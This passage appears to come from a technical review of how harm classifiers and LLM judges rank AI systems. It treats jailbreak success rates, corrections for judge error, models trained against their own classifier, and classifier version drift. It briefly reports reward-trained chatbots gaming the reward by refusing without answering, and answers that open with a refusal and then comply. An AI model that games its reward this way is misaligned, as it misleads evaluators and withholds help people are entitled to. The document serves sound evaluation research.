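The ranking from refusal matching had a moderate negative correlation with the human ranking, so attacks that people rated as more harmful tended to rank lower. Souly and colleagues found that attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers less capable, so the model may agree to help and then write something useless. A judge that looks only for refusals counts these useless answers as successes, so its false positive rate is highest on the attacks that reduce the model's capability most. Both s and f are therefore likely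 to differ widely between attacks, and a team comparing attacks should label a sample from each attack as well as from each system. The same researchers developed the StrongREJECT judges and the test, so the results may slightly favor those judges.

### Five judges ranking nine systems

Han and Kim tested the common belief that judges disagree with people on single items but still rank systems well. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8 across judges. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was lower than predicted, at 0.67.

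The human reference is one user's vote on each comparison. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. The voters' preference was statistically clear for 23 pairs of systems. The last column shows how many of these pairs each judge reached a clear conclusion on, and how many of those conclusions matched the voters' preference.

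| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Reversed pairs (of 36) | Conclusions that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

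Luna's conclusions were no better than chance. Sonnet and Opus did better than a tau of 0.67 suggests, because most of their reversals were on pairs that the voters could not clearly separate or for which the judge's own result was inconclusive.

A judge can misrank systems because it makes random mistakes, which average out over more verdicts, or because it favours some systems, which more verdicts don't correct. For each judge, Han and Kim simulated a judge with the same share of ties and the same rate of agreement with voters, but with its disagreements placed at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that covered 95% of its simulations.

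This doesn't mean that the disagreements were random. Nine systems give only 36 pairs, each reversal moves tau by 0.06, and systems of nearly equal quality change places through noise alone, so a few reversals caused by a leaning look the same as a few caused by chance. Only a more detailed comparison can separate the two. The leanings towards particular companies' systems described in the previous section each come from 870 or more comparisons and are far too large to be noise. The equivalent for a harm judge is to compare s and f between systems, which uses every labelled response instead of 36 pairs.

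The number of verdicts needed supports the same conclusion. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to do so on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 verdicts per pair.

**Checking one judge with another.** A team without human labels can repeat the comparison with a judge from a different company. This caught most of Luna's mistakes. Luna and Haiku reached the same clear conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs, and it was right on seven of them. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help, because they shared the same one mistake. A second judge can therefore expose a bad first judge, but two judges that agree may both be wrong.

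The study's reference is noisy because each comparison has only one vote. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results.

### A correction that made a wrong ranking worse

A team that finds that its judge is biased may want to correct each system's flagged rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator and rank the corrected rates. This requires s and f for each system, but the team may be tempted to measure them only once, on a system whose outputs people have already labelled, and use those values for every system.

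Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a judge read their reasoning and decided whether it led to the right answer. Here θ is the share of right answers, s is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of that lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

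| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, s and f from Qwen for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total as the shared set | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice the total | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

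The raw rates already put the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The reason is simple algebra. When both systems get the same s and f, the f cancels out of the difference:

corrected gap = (q₁ − f)/J − (q₂ − f)/J = (q₁ − q₂)/J

The judge's J on Qwen was 0.38, so the corrected gap is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. J is positive for any useful judge, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign of the gap. A shared correction therefore keeps the raw ranking and multiplies both bias and any real difference between systems, by 1.3 for a judge with a J of 0.77 and by 10 for one with a J of 0.1.

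The error in a single corrected rate follows the same pattern. If a team corrects system 1 with error rates measured on system 2, the estimate is off by:

bias = [θ₁(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₂)] / J₂

Mistral Large accepted 75% of Gemma's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, compared with 99% and 61% for Qwen. With θ₁ at 77%, the formula predicts that the estimate of Gemma's accuracy will be about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24%, or 52 points too low, and sampling error accounts for the difference between the predicted and actual errors.

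As a diagnostic, Fiedler proposes measuring J separately on each system and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with an interval. On biology, ΔJ was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), a clear sign that the systems should not share a correction. On mathematics, ΔJ was −0.12 and the interval (−0.25 to 0.02) included zero, but the shared correction failed there too. It gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the models were really within 0.3 points of each other. Fiedler concludes that an interval containing zero is necessary for sharing a correction but not sufficient.

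For rare harms, ΔJ is an even weaker test. The strong judge in the previous section had an s of 0.80 on both chatbots and an f of 3% on System A and 1% on System B. Its J is 0.77 on A and 0.79 on B, so ΔJ is only 0.02. But correcting both systems with A's error rates gives 2.0% for A and 0.5% for B, whose true rate is 3%. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where two equally harmful systems got success rates of 46% and 60%, ΔJ is zero. The exam models were right about three-quarters of the time, so differences in s dominated the bias. When harm is rare, differences in f matter most, as the previous section showed, and a small difference in f barely changes J. A team should therefore compare s and f separately and check f most carefully.

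### The cost of separate calibration

Separate calibration takes a labelled sample from every system, so ten systems need ten samples of the same size. Fiedler shows that the total need not grow for two systems, because PPI++ with half of the labels from each model used as many labels as the shared set. On mathematics it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to −5.0 to +3.4. Both intervals contain the true value and correctly indicate a near-tie.

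When harm is rare, the number of human labels needed depends heavily on which responses people read. Suppose the true gap in harm rates between Systems A and B is 1 point, and a team labels 300 harmless and 100 harmful responses from each system and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each separately. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 1.5 points. Reducing it to half a point would take nearly 7,000 harmless labels per system, mostly to estimate the false-positive rate f precisely enough.

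Reading flagged responses takes much less work, and a sample is enough, so people need not read all 791 as in the previous section. With 200 random flagged responses from each system, the estimated share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged is about 1.6% for A and 2.4% for B. The standard error of the difference is 0.24 points, so 400 labels are enough to put the systems in the right order. The team still has to check for differences in s, which it can do by sampling unflagged responses with borderline scores. At this rate, ten systems would need 2,000 labels plus the samples of unflagged responses. The team could reduce this by labelling responses only from systems whose flagged rates are close, since the others are unlikely to change places.

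### When to publish a ranking, a tie or nothing

A ranking of two systems is safe when the gap between their flagged rates is larger than the judge's unequal errors could plausibly produce. The calibration sample determines how large that error gap could be. With 300 harmless labels per system and an f of about 3% on both, the 95% interval for the difference in f is about ±2.7 points. If harm is rare, a gap in flagged rates smaller than this could come entirely from false flags. The 58-point gap between the attacks is easily large enough to rank them, but the 1.2-point gap between A and B is not.

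A large gap between two models on one run of the judge is not always enough to establish their order. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had six models answer the 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers using 12 prompts that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. The average tau between the resulting rankings was 0.89. The table shows five pairs of models, with the gap averaged over the 12 prompts. The last column is the share of resamples in which at least two prompts put the pair in opposite orders.

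| Pair | Average gap (points) | Order depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 | 10.2 | 1% or less |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 | 56% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 5.6 | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 68% |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | 84% |

GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 are about as far apart as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but the order of the first pair is much less stable. GPT-4.1's flagged rate stayed between 3% and 5% across prompts, while Kimi's ranged from 4% to 18%, apparently because Kimi gives many borderline answers that a stricter prompt flags and a more lenient one passes. GLM-5's rate rises and falls with Kimi's, so their order stays the same. When systems differ in how many borderline answers they give, the size of the gap alone is therefore a poor guide to whether their order will hold. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which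 prompt is right. The paper also describes MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest model, but in its own figures only DeepSeek's last place is secure, and MiniMax changes places with GPT-4.1 in about half of the resamples.

Two systems should share a rank when the interval for their gap includes zero after allowing for uncertainty in s and f. Such ties are common on leaderboards. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between two and seven of nine neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of test prompts, and the judge's variation between runs made at most one more pair indistinguishable. Adding prompts would therefore separate close systems better than rerunning the judge on the same ones.

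A team should withdraw a ranking, not just report a tie, if s or f clearly differs between the systems and the team has only a shared calibration set. It should do the same if J is close to zero on any of the systems, because no method is reliable then. On biology, even PPI++ with separate labels tripled Gemma's lead, though it got the direction right, and its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable answer. For Systems A and B, that would mean publishing no order until people had read the flagged responses.

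## Evaluating a system that was trained against the classifier

The comparisons so far assume that the judge was not used to build the systems it scores. Developers often break this assumption, because a classifier that detects harmful text is also convenient for removing it. Using the same classifier to measure the improvement then makes the evaluation circular. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-written reports, describes the related case of a language model scoring its own text. This can inflate scores, and it can happen by accident, for example when the writer and the scorer share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

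### How a classifier gets into a system

| Use | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Deletes documents that the classifier scores as harmful, then trains the language model on the rest |
| Reward | Has the classifier score the model's answers, and trains the model to give answers that score well (reinforcement learning) |
| Steering | Uses the classifier to make some words less likely while the model is writing |
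| Output filtering | Has the model write an answer, and withholds or replaces it if the classifier flags it |

All four make the system's outputs more likely to pass the classifier. Some of the outputs that pass are harmless, as the developer intended, and others are harmful ones that the classifier misses. The classifier's error rates therefore differ between the old and new outputs. Its sensitivity s falls if the change removes the harm that the classifier catches faster than the harm it misses. Its false positive rate f falls if the change removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

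### What the same judge reports before and after

Output filtering is the simplest case. Suppose System A's developer withholds all 454 responses that the judge flags and scores the remaining 9,546 with the same judge. The flagged rate falls from 4.54% to zero, a 100% cut, but 40 of the remaining responses (0.42%) are harmful, so the true harm rate falls by 79%. On these responses the judge's s and f are both zero, so its labels cannot distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

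A judge that played no part in improving a system can make the opposite error and understate the improvement. Suppose the developer trains System A on new examples written by people, which cuts the true harm rate by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%, and the judge's s and f stay the same. The flagged rate falls by only 31%, from 4.54% to 3.15%, because about two in three of the original flags were false and the false ones remain.

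When a system is trained with the judge as a reward, the same measured harm rate can correspond to very different amounts of actual harm. The last two rows of the table both assume that training removes 90% of the harm the judge catches and 90% of its false flags. They differ only in what happens to the harm the judge misses.

| Change to System A | Caught harm | Missed harm | False flags | Flagged rate (q) | True harm rate (θ) |
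|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 294 | 4.54% | 2.0% |
| Output filter using the judge | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0.42% |
| Training without the judge | 16 | 4 | 299 | 3.15% | 0.2% |
| Judge as reward, missed harm halves | 16 | 20 | 29 | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Judge as reward, missed harm doubles | 16 | 80 | 29 | 0.45% | 0.96% |

In both reward cases the flagged rate falls by 90%. The true harm rate falls by 82% if missed harm halves and by 52% if it doubles. If missed harm rose from 40 responses to 184, the system would be as harmful as before, but the flagged rate would still fall by 90%.

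Correcting the new flagged rate with the old s and f doesn't help. After the output filter, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be (0 − 0.03) / 0.77, or −3.9%.

A second judge gives some protection. The one in the earlier example has the same s and f as the first and shares 140 of its catches and 200 of its false flags. Among the 9,546 responses that survive the filter, it flags 20 harmful and 94 harmless ones, or 1.2%. This shows that the filter has not removed all the harm, but this rate is nearly three times the true one. The second judge's s on these outputs is only 0.50 and its f is 1%, so a team would have to recalibrate it too.

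### Detoxified models and the Perspective API

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested three ways of making a language model less toxic and checked the results with human raters. Their automatic scores all came from the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The three methods used different classifiers:

- **Data filtering** used Perspective itself. The researchers deleted web documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the training documents.
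- **Output filtering** used a separate classifier, which the researchers chose in order to keep Perspective out of the method. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- **Steering** used a method called PPLM, which has its own small classifier and adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes.

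The benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, has 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The next table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | Shares the scoring classifier? | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Data filtering at 0.05 | Yes | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filtering | No | 31% | 5% | 1% |
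| Steering | No | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | Partly | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The best earlier result, for the language model GPT-2 with PPLM, was 49% on toxic prompts and 17% on non-toxic ones. The combined methods cut these scores 6-fold and 17-fold. Output filtering with a separate classifier lowered the Perspective scores more than filtering the training data with Perspective did, so using Perspective for both filtering and scoring can't explain most of the reduction.

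People then rated 300 texts for each setting. Detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, so the researchers oversampled it and weighted the ratings to compensate. The human ratings also improved, and average human toxicity ratings largely tracked average Perspective scores.

Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification grew stronger. After the strongest interventions, most high-scoring texts were false positives. Those from one strongly filtered model included a beer description that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95. False positives often mentioned identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of texts scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, compared with 4.1% for the standard model.

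This doesn't show that the models had learned to fool Perspective, because a classifier with fixed error rates also loses precision as harm becomes rarer, as System A's judge did earlier. Detoxification did reduce toxicity by human standards, but it left Perspective a poor guide to further progress. If most of the remaining high-scoring texts are harmless, cutting scores further may mainly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues write that it is unclear whether further cuts would reduce toxicity as people judge it or only make the side effects worse. Those side effects were already large, since the model trained on the most heavily filtered data predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

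The paper's correlations give only mixed evidence that a classifier becomes less reliable when developers train against it. After data filtering with Perspective, the correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the separate classifier's correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This is what one would expect if training against Perspective had made its scores less informative. But output filtering with the separate classifier produced the reverse pattern. Perspective's correlation fell to 0.35, while the separate classifier's was 0.62. Each correlation comes from a few hundred texts and has a margin of error of about 0.1.

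The human study also had little power to find harm that Perspective missed. In each setting, only about 105 of the 300 texts were in the lowest Perspective range, with scores below 0.25 for the prompt and continuation together. Even if none of those were toxic, the rule of three would still allow a toxic share of nearly 3% among such texts.

### One classifier as both reward and metric

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) later used Perspective both as the reward for training GPT-2 with reinforcement learning and as the measure of success. It compared the trained model with two steering methods, GeDi and DExperts. The table shows the highest Perspective score among four outputs per prompt, averaged over the prompts.

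| Method | Perspective score (0–1) | Trained on Perspective's scores? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | No |
| GeDi | 0.154 | No |
| DExperts | 0.136 | No |
| Reward after the whole text | 0.130 | Yes |
| Reward after each sentence | 0.081 | Yes |

Comparing the two reward methods is fair because both pursue the same target, and the comparison supports the paper's main point that more frequent rewards teach the model faster. Comparing either of them with GeDi or DExperts is less fair because only the reward methods were trained on the scores used for the comparison. Wu and colleagues used human raters for their question-answering task but report only automatic scores for toxicity. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) set up their toxicity experiment the same way, with 1 minus the Perspective score as the reward and Perspective as the metric. They call such rewards "the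 ultimate indicators of performance". The rewards do measure performance on the training objective, but they don't show whether people would find the text less toxic.

Other results suggest that automatic rankings of detoxification methods are often right. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 with two other language models, one trained on comments that people had labelled toxic and one on comments labelled non-toxic. On non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13% by Perspective's scores. Three people then rated each of 960 comparisons between DExperts and four alternatives, and they judged DExperts less toxic more often than each alternative. One alternative was GPT-2 trained further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored least toxic. It had the advantage that Perspective both selected its training data and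 scored its output, yet DExperts beat it on both Perspective's scores and the human ratings.

The human ratings confirm the direction of the improvement but not its size. People rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, while the automatic figure fell from 52% to 13%. The two results measure different things, though, because the automatic one counts the worst of 25 continuations and the human one compares random pairs, most of which are probably harmless.

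Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, rescored their steered outputs with an open toxicity classifier because Perspective's scores can change over time. The relative results stayed the same, which is evidence that the order does not depend on one service, although two toxicity classifiers may share errors, as an earlier section showed for harm judges. Strengthening the steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 13.9% to 0.2%, but it also doubled perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model.

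### Held-out judges in recent safety training

A held-out judge is one that had no role in training the system. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that used Qwen3Guard as a reward for a small chat model. To avoid "metric hack", the developers measured the result with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard, and used WildGuard to count refusals. WildGuard is the more independent of the two judges, because the larger Qwen model comes from the same company as Qwen3Guard and the chat model.

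Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained chatbots to resist attacks spread over several conversation turns. The chatbot first writes its view of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. One version was trained with the HarmBench classifier as its reward, and the other with a simple rule and no judge. Each training conversation was built from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so the rule needed only to check that the written decision was right and that a reply existed. Without the second check, the chatbot could earn full reward by writing "refuse" and never answering.

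GPT-5 mini, which was not used in the training, judged both versions. The table shows the average share of safe answers on five sets of attacks.

| Training reward | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 60.5% | 92.9% | 71.1% | 87.6% |
| Rule, no judge | 66.3% | 90.4% | 71.8% | 93.4% |

The gains from training against the HarmBench classifier therefore held when a different judge scored the outputs. Training against the classifier worked better than training against the rule on one model and worse on the other, so a developer may be able to leave the judge out of training without losing much. Leaving it out removes the circularity of training and evaluating with the same judge. With both rewards, Llama's refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from about 8% to more than 20%, which no harm judge would detect. Any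 harm judge will rate a system as safer if it refuses more, so the evaluation also needs a set of harmless requests.

Checking the training judge itself is sensible. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, includes a human check of the grades GPT-4o gave as rewards. But such a check applies only to outputs similar to the ones people checked, and training keeps changing the outputs.

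**Judges from the developer's own company** pose a weaker form of the same problem, because they had no direct role in training but may share data and preferences with the system. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge AI agents. For each of four models from those companies, it replaced the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rescored 250 samples. The share of answers labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and the intervals for all four changes included zero. Replacing one judge of three can change the panel's verdict only when the other two disagree, so a single judge could have a larger bias than this test shows.

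*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a larger effect: GPT-5.5 graded its own answers more leniently than judges from other companies did. Adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the difference was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the study had only 50 questions and the interval included zero. Leaving out any one judge did not change the ranking of the four models.

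### Where the remaining harm goes

*Jev-as-a-Reward* is the most detailed study of missed harm during training. Its reward judge, Jev, is a commercial product that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers trained two small chat models, one Llama and one Qwen, with a reward of 1 minus that probability. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the outputs during training but did not affect the reward.

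The researchers tracked the answers that the held-out judges labeled harmful but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence, both as a share of all harmful answers and as a share of all answers to harmful requests. For System A, the closest equivalents are 1 − s, or 20%, and θ(1 − s), or 0.4%. If training halves the missed harm and removes 90% of the caught harm, as in the table above, the share of harm that the judge misses rises from 20% to 56%, while missed harm falls from 0.4% to 0.2% of outputs.

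Jev showed the same pattern. The share of harm that it confidently passed rose in 37 of 44 comparisons. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of harm it confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, that amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. A team that looked only at the share would conclude that training was pushing harm past the judge, when the harm it passed and the harm it caught were both falling.

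Two changes to the reward gave worse results:

- **A yes-or-no reward.** The researchers gave Llama full reward if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The amount of confidently passed harm then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs. The model still looked much safer on the HarmBench benchmark, where attack success fell from 28.7% to between 16% and 17%. A likely cause is that all eight answers to a request earned the same reward in 92% of cases, so training learned only from the rest, in large steps.
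- **WildGuard as the reward judge.** By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of passed harm did not change. By gpt-oss-120b's, it rose in both runs, and in one of them significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

If gpt-oss-120b was right, a team that used Qwen3Guard as its only held-out judge would have missed the second problem. Nobody checked these answers by hand, but a separate benchmark, StrongREJECT, supports gpt-oss-120b's judgments, since the trained models scored as more harmful on it than the original.

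Held-out judges can also overstate missed harm. Two annotators labelled the 200 answers described earlier, which came from the end of two Llama runs. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful, with an interval of 5.0% to 23.3%. The researchers estimate that the held-out judges overstated the level of confidently passed harm seven- to nine-fold. The human labels are also unreliable, because the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21 and never both labelled one of these answers harmful. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether missed harm rose or fell by human standards.

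### A design for evaluating such a system

These results suggest evaluating the system with three separate sources of evidence: a classifier that was not used to train it, human labels, and a comparison with the system before the change.

1. Use the training judge's score only to monitor training, and leave it out of the safety claim.
2. Choose a held-out judge from another developer that learned from different data, and preferably use two. Welbl and colleagues' separate classifier was independent of Perspective, but both had learned from online comments that people had rated for toxicity.
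3. Send the same requests to the system before and after training. Keep these requests out of the training data, and include harmless ones to measure refusals.
4. Draw a random sample of outputs from each version, including outputs that the training judge passes. Mix them so that the people labelling them can't tell which version wrote each one.
5. Compare the amount of missed harm as well as its share of all harm.

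For System A with the output filter, labeling 1,000 random responses from each version would find about 20 harmful ones before the change and 4 after it. The 95% interval for the cut in harm would run from about 40% to 93%, which is wide but excludes both no improvement and the 100% cut measured by the judge.

Detecting a rise in missed harm takes more work. If training doubled the missed harm from 40 responses to 80, people would need to label about 6,400 random unflagged responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. The second judge from the earlier example can narrow the search. Before training, it flags only 114 of the responses that the training judge passes, and 20 of these are harmful. If it still catches half of the missed harm after training, it would flag about 140 such responses, 40 of them harmful. People could read all 250 or so in a day or two, and would have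 about a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant increase.

This shortcut fails if training also increases the harm that the second judge misses. People should therefore label a random sample of the responses that both judges pass from each version of the system. In System A, the 9,432 responses that both judges pass before training contain the other 20 misses. If people labeled 1,000 of these responses and found no harm, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit at about 28 harmful responses among the 9,432.

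## Reporting the validation and repeating it when the judge changes

A judge's s and f describe one version of the judge, applying one harm criterion to one kind of output. They no longer apply when any of these changes. The provider may retrain or withdraw the judge, the team may rewrite its harm policy, or a new release of the system being tested may write differently from the one whose outputs people labelled.

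Changing the judge can make results misleading even when the new judge is more accurate. Suppose a provider retrains System A's judge, which raises s from 0.80 to 0.85 and cuts f from 3% to 1%. The flagged rate on the same 10,000 responses falls from 4.54% to 2.68%. A team that used the old judge on last year's release and the new judge on an equally harmful new release would report that harm had fallen by 41%.

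### Perspective API

Something like this happened with the toxicity classifier Perspective, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without announcing it, and researchers could not use earlier versions. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

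In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts, starting with the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective had first scored these before September 2020. By February 2023, the number it scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper's text says 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

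Many of the largest changes look like corrected mistakes. The score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Nobody relabelled the prompts, so the changes in s and f are unknown, but these examples suggest that the new version made fewer false flags.

The retraining also changed the toxicity ranking on HELM, a public benchmark that scores many language models on the same tests. HELM had kept the toxicity score each model received when it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark began. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least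 toxic models hardly changed rank.

Comparisons between papers had the same problem. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had appeared only a few months before the rescoring, and its paper took the scores of other methods from the 2021 DExperts paper. Rescoring lowered UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. It also lowered the other methods' scores, and UDDIA came out more toxic relative to them than its paper had reported. Rescoring has to cover the prompts as well. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the models' continuations and kept the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored both.

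Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February, so only teams that already have access can still score texts. Before the closure, they should score their stored outputs with both Perspective and its replacement. Without both sets of scores, nobody will be able to tell whether a difference between an old score and a new one comes from the system or the classifier.

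Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare later classifiers with a fixed baseline. The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, and some texts may disappear from the platforms that host them.

They argue that dependence on one company's tool caused problems well before the closure. For example, researchers could measure that Perspective over-flagged African-American English but could not find out why, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or how. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so harm later in a long chatbot answer would not have affected the score.

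Their proposed replacement is a set of open classifiers that no single vendor controls, with numbered versions, a stated definition of what each one measures, published training data and annotation rules, and funding from several institutions. No existing tool meets these requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses its definition of toxicity. Llama Guard users can supply their own definition in a prompt, but few record which version of the prompt they used. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation tool without changing the tool's name.

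Open, versioned classifiers make results easier to reproduce, since anyone can keep a copy and rerun it. They do less for accuracy, because a classifier frozen in 2026 will miss slurs that people invent in 2028. A team therefore needs an updated judge alongside the frozen one. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. They have not built a replacement or estimated its cost.

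### Newer versions and newer outputs

Newer judges are not always stricter, despite the common assumption, so a team can't rely on adjusting the average to allow for an upgrade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared consecutive models from the same family as judges of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific criticisms of each.

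In the three open-weight families, replacing the judge changed between 37% and 59% of the top 30% of proposals. Rerunning the same version also changes some of them, and the new version added 12 to 35 points to that. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on about 50 texts of known quality, which takes around 200 calls, and choosing the remedy by what has gone wrong:

- If only the average has moved, adjust the scores.
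- If the order of the texts has changed, rescore the old texts, because no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order.
- If the judge no longer separates good texts from bad, don't use it.

For a harm judge, the first case corresponds to a shifted cutoff and the last to a J near zero. The cutoffs for this test were chosen after some of the data had been seen, though the test gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs. A harm audit would need more than 50 texts, because 50 give little information about f.

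Upgrading the judge does not guarantee better accuracy either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring versions in two model families on four human-labelled datasets. Only 2 of 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that the validation of the original StrongREJECT judge does not automatically carry over when a team runs the same prompt on another model.

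An unchanged judge can also lose accuracy if the outputs it rates change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had language models rate shopping-assistant conversations for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of conversations partway through. One judge's typical error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points after the change, though its model and prompt stayed the same. The researchers had tuned this prompt to earlier human ratings, and just after the change it did about 12% worse than the untuned original. A prompt tuned closely to past labels may therefore rate later outputs poorly.

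In seven of eight settings, retuning when recent errors passed a threshold worked about as well as, or better than, retuning on a fixed schedule. The experiment assumed that a human immediately rated every conversation, which doesn't happen in any deployed system.

### A maintenance routine

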